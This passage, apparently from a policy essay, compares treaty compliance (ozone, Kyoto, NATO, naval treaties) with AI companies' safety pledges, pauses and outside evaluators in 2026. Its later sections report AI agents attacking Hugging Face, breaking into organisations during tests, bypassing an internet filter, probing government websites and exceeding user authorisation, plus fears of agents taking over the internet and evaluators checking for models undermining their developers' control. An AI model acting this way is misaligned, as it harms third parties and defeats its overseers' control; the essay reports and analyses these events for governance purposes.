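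The treaty now has 198 parties, which have phased out around 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). A United Nations scientific panel estimated in 2022 that ozone would return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over the Antarctic by about 2066.

Sceptics could reply that cutting CFCs was easy because substitutes were cheap. American companies became less hostile to controls in 1986, after making progress on safe replacements. Barrett adds that the makers of CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market when it closed the old one. By its own government's figures, the United States would have gained by acting alone, so its compliance is no evidence of a norm that required sacrifice.

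CFC substitutes were not obviously cheap for everyone in 1987. The European Community wanted only a freeze, and Britain was protecting its own producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. The Montreal Protocol probably made substitutes cheaper, since firms could invest in them knowing that their old products would be phased out. I think cheap substitutes best explain why rich countries wanted the treaty and could afford to pay for others. They are a weaker explanation for India, which joined only after its trade was at risk and money was on offer.

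There has been some cheating under the arrangement. While developing countries could still legally make CFCs, smugglers took some to rich countries that had banned them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for about five years, although governments claimed that production had almost stopped. Later research traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers. Air samples can reveal a breach that no government has reported, but tracing it to a country requires nearby measuring stations. In 2026 the Multilateral Fund set aside $9.25 million for pilot projects to improve regional monitoring, according to its *landmark decisions define 98th meeting executive committee*.

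Money is now a source of strain. In 2016 the parties extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many products. These don't harm ozone, but they warm the climate. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), the treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, but the parties settled on $695 million, nearly half of it carried over from earlier budgets. The United States had repeatedly complained that the previous budget was too high, according to the campaign group EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions*. Because the treaty ties developing countries' duties to the money they receive, a large shortfall would give them a reason to delay.

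### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. The target cut was 8% for the European Union, 7% for the United States, and 6% for Canada and Japan. Developing countries had no binding limits, whereas the Montreal Protocol had set limits for them but allowed them more time to comply.

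Five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution introduced by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would limit American emissions without also setting limits for developing countries in the same period. Many senators feared that factories would move to countries without limits. President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

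Sunstein points out that developing countries had not accepted limits in the same period under the Montreal Protocol either, yet its ratification was unanimous. This suggests that cost mattered at least as much as the principle of equal treatment. Using estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, Sunstein puts the cost of Kyoto to the United States at $325 billion and the benefit at only $12 billion. Worldwide trade in emissions permits would have cut the cost to $91 billion, still far more than the benefit. These estimates depend heavily on the weight given to harm in the distant future, and Sunstein treats them as rough. But a government that believed them would have had reason to stay out even if China had accepted a limit. Exempting China and India made the bargain worse, since their growing emissions would cancel out much of other countries' reductions.

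The countries with the most to gain from cutting emissions were also poorly placed to bring the cuts about. In the same economists' projections, warming of 2.5°C would cost India 4.9% of its national income and Africa 3.9%, but the United States only 0.45% and China 0.22%. Russia would gain slightly. If side payments followed self-interest alone, India would have had to pay the United States to cut its emissions, although the United States had done far more to cause the problem. Ozone was different because the rich countries that had caused most of the damage also expected to gain a great deal from stopping it.

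After the United States withdrew its support for the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan demanded more in return for taking part, and refused to ratify unless they received generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests and land. Russia and Ukraine only had to keep their emissions at 1990 levels, and the collapse of Soviet industry had already brought them far below that. They could sell the difference as permits, and so in effect be paid for cuts that had already happened.

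The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing a target was weak. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the following period. But the country could refuse to join the next agreement unless its new limit was high enough to offset the penalty, or it could join and then break that agreement too. Barrett describes such punishments as self-inflicted, because no other country carries them out.

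Canada's withdrawal showed how little the Kyoto Protocol's penalties deterred. In 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30% above its target. In December 2011 it gave notice that it would leave the protocol, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, before anyone could hold it to account for its emissions over the commitment period. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying in would mean spending about C$14 billion on permits from abroad, and that an agreement could not work without limits on the United States and China. Canada's position was much like B's, since it faced a high cost, its largest trading partner was not showing restraint, and nobody would compensate it or punish it for leaving.

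In 2016 Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found that all 36 countries that took full part in the Kyoto Protocol's first period had complied, nine of them only by using permits and other credits. Global emissions still rose. Downs and his co-authors would expect both results, since several of the targets required little that was not already happening and the country with the costliest target had stayed out.

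Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country, rich or poor, chooses its own target and must submit a new one every five years. It has to report on its progress but faces no penalty if it falls short. Almost every country joined, since none had to accept a target set by others. Yet a country can also choose a target that costs it nothing. Shortly before the agreement, India announced plans to double its coal production, and Barrett told Inside Climate News that the rest of the world "just pretty much shrugged its shoulders".

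The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, even though the agreement's targets are voluntary. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in November 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries met all their pledges, and by 2.8°C under existing policies. The agreement may have encouraged countries to do more, but cheaper solar panels and batteries would have reduced emissions without it. Governments still disagree about what they owe one another. Their annual climate summit ended in November 2026 without an overall pact because of disputes over fossil fuels, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

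### NATO's spending targets

NATO's members share the cost of deterring an attack, a public good that most of them want. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained why the largest members would pay more than their share. Suppose that one country's economy is five times the size of another's, and that on their own the large country would buy 100 units of defence and the small one would buy 20. If they form an alliance and the large country buys its 100 units, the small one already has five times the defence it would have bought, so it has little reason to add more. The large country then pays nearly all of the cost, though it has only five-sixths of their joint income.

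Olson and Zeckhauser found that in 1964, NATO members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of them on defence. They attributed this to each country following its own interest, not to smaller allies being less honourable, so they expected moral appeals to do little. They suggested instead that allies share the cost of each additional unit of defence, so that a small ally would get more for every dollar it spent. The theory fits some kinds of defence better than others. Todd Sandler and John Forbes argued in 1980 that the pattern had weakened as NATO came to rely less on American nuclear weapons and more on conventional forces, because a country's own troops protect its own territory first.

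From 2006, NATO's members had an informal guideline of spending 2% of national income on defence, but most kept spending less. In September 2014, six months after Russia annexed Crimea, the members below 2% promised at a summit in Wales to "aim to move towards" it within a decade. The promise is vague by Franck's standard of determinacy, since a government could keep it by raising its spending slightly. Only the United States, Britain and Greece met the guideline that year, and by 2021 fewer than ten of the thirty members did. NATO's estimates for 2025, published that August, were the first to show every member with armed forces at 2% or more.

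At The Hague in June 2025, NATO members set a much higher target of 5% of GDP by 2035, with at least 3.5% going to core defence and up to 1.5% to related spending such as roads, bridges and cybersecurity. They must submit yearly plans and will review progress in 2029. In the 2025 estimates, only Poland, Lithuania and Latvia were above 3.5%. Spain's prime minister said his country could meet its military commitments with about 2.1%.

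Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the most obvious explanation for the rise. Most members reached 2% only afterwards, and those spending the largest shares of their income are close to Russia. Poland spent about 4.5% of its income on defence in 2025, compared with 3.2% for the United States. Olson and Zeckhauser's theory would not predict that a medium-sized ally would spend a larger share than the largest one, but Poland is protecting its own border as well as the alliance.

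American pressure is another explanation. In February 2024 Donald Trump said he had once told an ally that he would encourage Russia to do whatever it wanted to members that did not pay. Withholding protection from them would make defence less of a public good, but it is hard to abandon one ally without making its neighbours less safe. The war had also given Europeans strong reasons to spend before Trump made this threat.

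The target itself seems to have had some effect too. Belgium, Canada, Italy, Portugal and Spain, all far from the fighting, were within about a hundredth of a percentage point of 2% in the 2025 estimates. Fear of Russia alone would not bring so many governments to the same round number. Italy reached it partly by counting spending it had previously left out. A shared target can evidently raise the contributions of members that feel little danger, but they tend to stop once they reach it.

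### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships at enormous expense. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the total weight of their battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The treaty also stopped almost all construction of these ships for ten years.

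Japan's naval planners had wanted a fleet 70% the size of the American one, which they thought would be just enough to defeat the Americans near Japan after they had lost strength crossing the Pacific. The chief delegate, navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% because he thought Japan would do worse without a treaty. The navy was already taking around a third of the government's budget, and the United States could afford to build far more ships, so a ceiling on both fleets could leave Japan relatively stronger than an open race would.

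Japan also received something in return. The United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines and Hong Kong, which made it harder for them to fight near Japan. Japan could also keep the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the Americans had wanted it to scrap. Japan might have got more if American codebreakers had not been reading its government's telegrams. They learned that its delegates had permission to settle for 60%, so the Americans held out for that figure. In the example of A and B, this is like A discovering the smallest payment that B would accept.

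Competition soon moved to other ships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but did not limit how many cruisers a country could have. The maximum quickly became the standard design, and Japan had built twelve heavy cruisers by the early 1930s. Aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons did not count towards the limits, so Japan planned the *Ryūjō* to weigh less than that. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on cruisers, mainly because Britain wanted many small ones and the United States wanted fewer large ones.

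The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed most of these gaps. It gave Japan roughly 70% of the American tonnage in cruisers, destroyers and submarines together, but only 60% in heavy cruisers. Many Japanese naval officers were furious that the government had accepted these limits over the objections of the naval staff. In November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died of his wounds the following year.

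Japanese opponents of the naval treaties saw their country's lower ratio as a mark of inferior status as well as a military risk. Western governments had rejected a Japanese proposal for a clause on racial equality in 1919, and in 1924 the United States barred Japanese immigrants. In 1934 Japan demanded the same naval limit as Britain and the United States. Both refused, and in December Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. The limits expired at the end of 1936.

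It is hard to tell how much of this was about status. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931, which made a war with the United States more likely, and its admirals wanted a larger budget. In 1934 Britain explored a compromise that would recognise Japan's equal status if Japan voluntarily kept to a smaller building programme, but Japan did not accept it. Resentment at being ranked third helped the treaty's opponents win support at home, but by then the navy also wanted the ships.

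Leaving the treaty turned out much as Katō had feared, because the ratio that Japanese planners had called humiliating had also limited the American fleet. In 1940 the US Congress approved an expansion of the fleet by about 70%. By late 1941, Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's strength to about 30% by 1944.

### Payments, penalties, status and checking

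The ozone payments worked partly because they were conditional. Money went to specific projects, and both sides could hold something back if the other failed to deliver. Japan's reward at Washington was a promise about bases, which mattered less to its navy once the navy decided it needed a larger fleet. For decades, NATO allies received American protection whatever they spent, so it gave them little reason to spend more. Under Kyoto, developing countries received money for individual projects that reduced emissions but did not have to accept any limit in return.

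Penalties for outsiders are most believable when they do little harm to whoever imposes them. Barrett contrasts the Kyoto Protocol with world trade law. When the United States imposed steel tariffs in 2002 that broke trade rules, the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and the United States backed down before they took effect. The European Union could aim its retaliation at the offender, but if it had answered a breach of Kyoto by emitting more, it would have harmed everyone, including itself. Refusing to sell advanced chips to an AI developer that rejected a safety agreement would be closer to the trade penalties, although the chipmakers would lose sales.

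Barrett also warns that trade penalties would lack legitimacy if countries thought the agreement behind them was unfair, and might only start a trade war. That complaint was weak against the ozone treaty after 1990, because a country that joined could expect to have its extra costs paid. Without the fund, a developing country facing the same trade ban could have said that rich countries were using it to protect their own markets.

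The cases also suggest that unequal terms are easier to accept when they are temporary or favour the weaker party. The ozone treaty gave poorer countries a later deadline but the same end point. The naval treaty set Japan's lower rank as a fixed ratio, which was unpopular despite advantages elsewhere in the agreement. Kyoto's division was also fixed, so China remained exempt even after it became the world's largest emitter. A limit on computing power that gave one country a permanently smaller share would invite the same resentment as the naval ratio, while a rule based on current capability would change as countries caught up.

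Checking was easiest where the restricted activity left traces that a government could not hide. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign observers could watch, and CFCs turn up in air samples. A ship's weight was harder to judge from outside, and several of Japan's cruisers were heavier than the treaty allowed. NATO's members report their own defense spending, so Italy could change what it counted. But easy checking was not enough to make governments comply. Canada's government published figures years in advance showing that it would miss its Kyoto target, and it still withdrew from the protocol without penalty.

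## What AI companies have promised and done

An AI company can withdraw from its own safety policy by publishing a new version, without the year's notice that Canada had to give before leaving the Kyoto Protocol. Several of these policies also contain an escape clause that lets the company relax its commitment, usually if a rival has not shown the same restraint.

### Pledges to pause and their escape clauses

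Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company sorted models into safety levels with increasingly strict precautions, and promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its precautions fell behind what its models required. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, the company said it could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions", in consultation with governments.

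Anthropic widened the exception in an October 2024 revision. If another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would also publicly acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate. This reasoning works for the accident that threatens A and B, which happens unless both delay, but not for dangers that add up, because a second reckless developer then increases the total danger.

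Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If it has such a lead, it promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until the lead is gone. Under this burden-sharing rule the leader waits, but the wait could be short, because Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also decides for itself how large its lead is.

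OpenAI added its own clause when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 says that Google's adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", but sets no conditions like OpenAI's.

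A company can include an escape clause in good faith. B would lose 12 by restraining alone, so it might refuse to promise restraint unless it could stop once A defected. But A needs to know what would release B from its promise. OpenAI's trigger is partly visible, because anyone can see a release but can't always tell whether the safeguards are comparable. Google's wording gives a rival almost no idea of what Google would do.

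The Seoul commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in May 2024, have no exception for a rival's conduct. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai, but not DeepSeek. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so a company that wanted to continue could raise them. The escape clauses that came later are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise unless they are treated as raising the thresholds.

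### Studies of compliance

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) examines eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the Biden administration, starting in July 2023, on matters such as security testing and protecting model weights. It uses a rubric to score each company on public evidence that it kept its commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

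These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company might guard its weights carefully but publish nothing about how it does so, partly to avoid helping thieves. But a rival deciding whether to match its precautions has no more information than the researchers did, so a company that scores zero gives others little assurance even if it has kept its promise.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published after Seoul against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 52%. One of the most common gaps was that companies did not say what level of capability would make them pause development. A company that has not said when it would pause can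 hardly break its promise. Downs and his co-authors would expect this of organisations that write their own rules.

Even a stated threshold can be difficult to apply. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

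Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, quotes her comment that it looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. The estimates are uncertain, so none of this proves that the company broke a promise. But Anthropic both measured its own acceleration and decided whether it had reached the threshold, and outsiders could see how close the decision was only if they had access to the private report.

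### From the July letter to OpenAI's August pause

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by employees of AI companies, asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could slow automated AI research if necessary. It did not ask the signatories' employers to slow down. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the request was to prepare for a slowdown that might be needed later. The statement had 1,224 signatures when he wrote.

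Who signed the letter may have mattered more than what it requested. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google's head of AI safety and alignment, and Amodei. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. In Bicchieri's terms, the letter could change what developers believed others thought they should do, but it gave them no evidence that anyone was already doing it.

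OpenAI's first big slowdown came weeks later, after its models attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August it said it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on models it meant to release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later, on 3 September, it began to roll out GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

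Rivals continued to release models that month. Hindustan Times reported the release of Meta's Muse Glimmer on 10 August, 9to5Mac reported the release of Grok 4.6 by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (also called xAI) two days later, and Bloomberg reported the release of a test version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash on 21 August. These developers did not hold back finished products to match OpenAI's pause, but they were not necessarily taking advantage of it, since their models were probably almost finished before anyone knew about it.

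Anthropic came closest to matching OpenAI. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had its own reason, because in July it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after the August announcement.

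### Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a group of AI agents could work together against targets nobody had given them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of this kind could take over the entire internet. He thought every leading company should act as if the attack had been its own failure.

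The essay called for a slowdown, but Anthropic committed itself to only one of his three steps, giving outside evaluators continuing access so that others could check on it. The other two, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries and then agreements with governments such as China's, depended on other people. Granting access requires a company to give up much less than slowing down would, and it is a sensible place to start if developers are in an assurance game, since a company that can show its restraint gives its rivals a reason to join in.

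*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would use them too. In a longer statement a few days later, covered by The Free Press Journal, he accepted that pacing would slow OpenAI's progress but said it would be "well worth this cost". He said OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead, before any large reinforcement learning run likely to make a model much more capable, and he hoped other laboratories would do the same. He also said companies did not need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law to act.

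Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing". According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also supported Amodei's call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump rejected it. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, which would need fewer of them if they slowed down.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had already delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). If that is right, Meta showed restraint while rejecting the norm. It is good for a company to delay its own model whenever it sees a problem, but its rivals still cannot count on it to wait when they find a problem in theirs.

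### OpenAI's September pause and the shelved model

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs bypassed a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to other failures by OpenAI, in which its agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

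Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what users had authorised it to do. Withholding a nearly finished product is usually more expensive than pausing research, because the company has already paid to develop it. But a model that ignores its instructions is also a poor product, and some customers would have noticed the problem.

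Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google presented Argon, the first of its Gemini 4 models, on 30 September. Google opened Argon to more users on 13 October and released three more models between 10 and 18 November, according to Monitorul de Galati's *Google lansează Gemini 4, o familie de patru modele AI*. So in the month when OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, customers could get a model newer than Astra from either rival.

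It is hard to say how much business OpenAI lost as a result. Astra remained on sale, and OpenAI has published no estimate of the "real competitive cost" it says it incurred. OpenAI has a reason to emphasise that cost, because it uses the September pause to argue for shared standards based on capability thresholds, but its claim is plausible.

### Anthropic's delay and Google's releases

Unlike OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's delay was not prompted by an incident, according to the company. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei writes that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had. It therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that the company also moved more than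 100 technical staff to safety work from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models. These staff advance frontier AI capabilities, so moving them is better evidence of sacrifice than hiring the same number of new safety researchers.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successors, far short of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Still, Anthropic accepted this delay alone, and the length may indicate how long the company thinks it can wait when nobody else has to.

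Some readers doubted that the six weeks were a sacrifice. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. This is a fair question given METR's findings. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October. With those models to refine, Anthropic may not lose much by starting the next one six weeks late.

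Another commenter replied that after so public a statement, secretly racing ahead would be outrageous and someone inside would probably report it. That is a good reason to believe pretraining has stopped. It does not help much with Archimedes' question, because an employee can report a run that started early but cannot easily show that the company would have waited anyway. METR's staff inside Anthropic could look for the original schedule.

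Google did well in the market that autumn, though it isn't clear that Anthropic's restraint helped. It launched Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, promising frontier-level ability at a lower cost (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). The model came third on a widely used index of AI models, according to Constantin (2026), *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*. It matched Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents at about half the cost per task. Users of OpenRouter, a service offering many companies' models, then spent more in a day on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to HeadTopics, *「Gemini 4 Neon」が好調なGoogleがAIモデルへの支出額でAnthropicを抜きOpenRouterで首位に* (in Japanese).

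Price and speed explain this better than the delay does. Anthropic had postponed a model that was not yet on sale, and it kept selling all its existing models. If Google gains from the delay, it will be in 2027, when Anthropic's next generation arrives later than it otherwise would have. One service's daily spending is also a small part of the market.

Google's release of four models in seven weeks did not necessarily go against Amodei's call either. Pacing is about how fast the most advanced AI improves, and a model in third place does not set that speed. Still, a company close behind can use a leader's pause to catch up. About two weeks after Neon's launch, Google extended it to another product, its AI search mode for paying subscribers. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released a statement that offered data and proposed common standards but announced no new delay.

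### Embedded evaluators in practice

The September pledges to admit outside evaluators are easier to check than the pauses, because the evaluators have described their terms. Both companies promised "employee-like access". Later that month, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, explained why such access matters in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to test mostly finished models shortly before release, which could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face because the problem arose much earlier in development.

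Anthropic admitted a team from METR on 15 October. It sorts its outside reviewers into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the highest. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic was also working with the consultancy Accenture and was in early talks with Hugging Face. An agreement would give Hugging Face, a victim of another laboratory's failure, a role in checking Anthropic.

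OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a pilot with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's assessment is the most fully described. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or their developers' control. The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

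| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Access | Tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, data and records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others |
| Publishing | No prior approval; redactions in limited categories | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not because it is unfavourable |

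Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something, but the public may never learn what the employee was worried about.

The other three have narrower roles. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR will study one reinforcement learning run, OpenAI's largest so far, and that OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR had proposed more. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the footnote is OpenAI's own. Transluce may speak only to researchers whom OpenAI has approved. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an inspector's.

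Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that employees help outsiders find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Assessors who see only the records they ask for must know what to ask for. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors may request conversations with other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

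OpenAI has therefore not given the access that Altman promised in September. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord of late September and did not mention Altman's pledge. The pilot is still an improvement on the investigation after the Hugging Face attack, when outside investigators had only six days on site in total and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they found unreliable. Apollo will have four months, which will at least let people do more of the analysis.

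Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise, though thezvi thinks that neither company gives full employee-like access. Its biggest test so far was a separate METR study that began before the embedded programme. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

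Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the evidence was commercially sensitive and would have given others a "roadmap" for going faster. I find the second reason fairly persuasive, since explaining how to speed up AI research would work against efforts to slow it down. The cuts mean that rivals have to trust METR's judgement about Anthropic without seeing why METR reached it. They may do so, but they would probably trust it more if the same evaluator had equal access to all of them.

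No rival has yet joined OpenAI and Anthropic in offering outside evaluators employee-like access. Google and Meta let METR assess some of their internal models in its pilot early in the year. Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House accord, which called for outside auditors or evaluators. That is a weaker promise than employee-like access, so OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed to scrutiny than the rivals they are asking to join them.

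### Was any of it costly restraint?

A company's restraint is evidence of a working norm if the company holds back even when it is tempted to defect, but would stop holding back once its rivals defected. OpenAI's two pauses are weak evidence of such a norm because both came after its agents had escaped their limits, when carrying on might have led to a worse incident, more lawsuits or a ban. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). A company facing that risk has good legal reasons to stop and repair its systems even if it feels no duty towards its competitors.

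OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public could encourage or discourage restraint. Investors would be wary of a company whose agents attack other firms, so restraint might raise the share price. But by mid-September OpenAI had said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News. If safety was the reason, the delay was a considerable sacrifice, but it may also have been a bad time to sell shares.

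Anthropic's delay is better evidence because no incident forced it. It also came when waiting meant giving up more progress than it once had. If METR is right that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, a six-week delay lost as much progress as a delay of more than eleven weeks would have earlier. But the faster progress also made the next model more dangerous, so Anthropic had more to gain from caution too.

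Anthropic had other motives for the delay too. Part of the time was for protecting the model's weights, which are among the company's most valuable assets. Securing them against theft is worth the expense whatever rivals do. Anthropic had already sold $81 billion of shares in its stock market debut on 19 November, according to WSOC-TV. It announced the delay too late to help sell those shares, but a reputation for caution may have helped.

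Pressure from staff is the motive closest to a norm. Over a thousand employees had signed the July letter, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about the danger of AI. If managers slow down because their engineers think every laboratory should, the engineers hold the norm and the company follows it to keep them. This may be enough, but it would fail at a company whose engineers did not share that view or were easier to replace.

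The companies' written pledges explain little of this. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind, removed that general promise in February 2026, and delayed a model nine months later. The delay may have followed from a narrower commitment it kept, to wait when it is well ahead, but Amodei presented it as a choice to hold the company to a higher standard. Altman's pledge on evaluators was clear and recent, but OpenAI has not yet kept it. A rival trying to predict either company's actions would learn more from that company's recent incidents and the size of its lead than from its policy documents.

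No company has yet shown that its restraint depends on what others do. Amodei still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. One commenter on the delay interprets Anthropic's position as asking everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone. A conditional cooperator would behave roughly this way, but so far Anthropic has slowed down a little without waiting for the others. It said it would extend the delay if its safety work had not progressed enough by January. If a rival has overtaken it by then and it still extends the delay, self-interest will be a much weaker explanation for its restraint.

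## Compulsory rules, antitrust law and the charge of protecting incumbents

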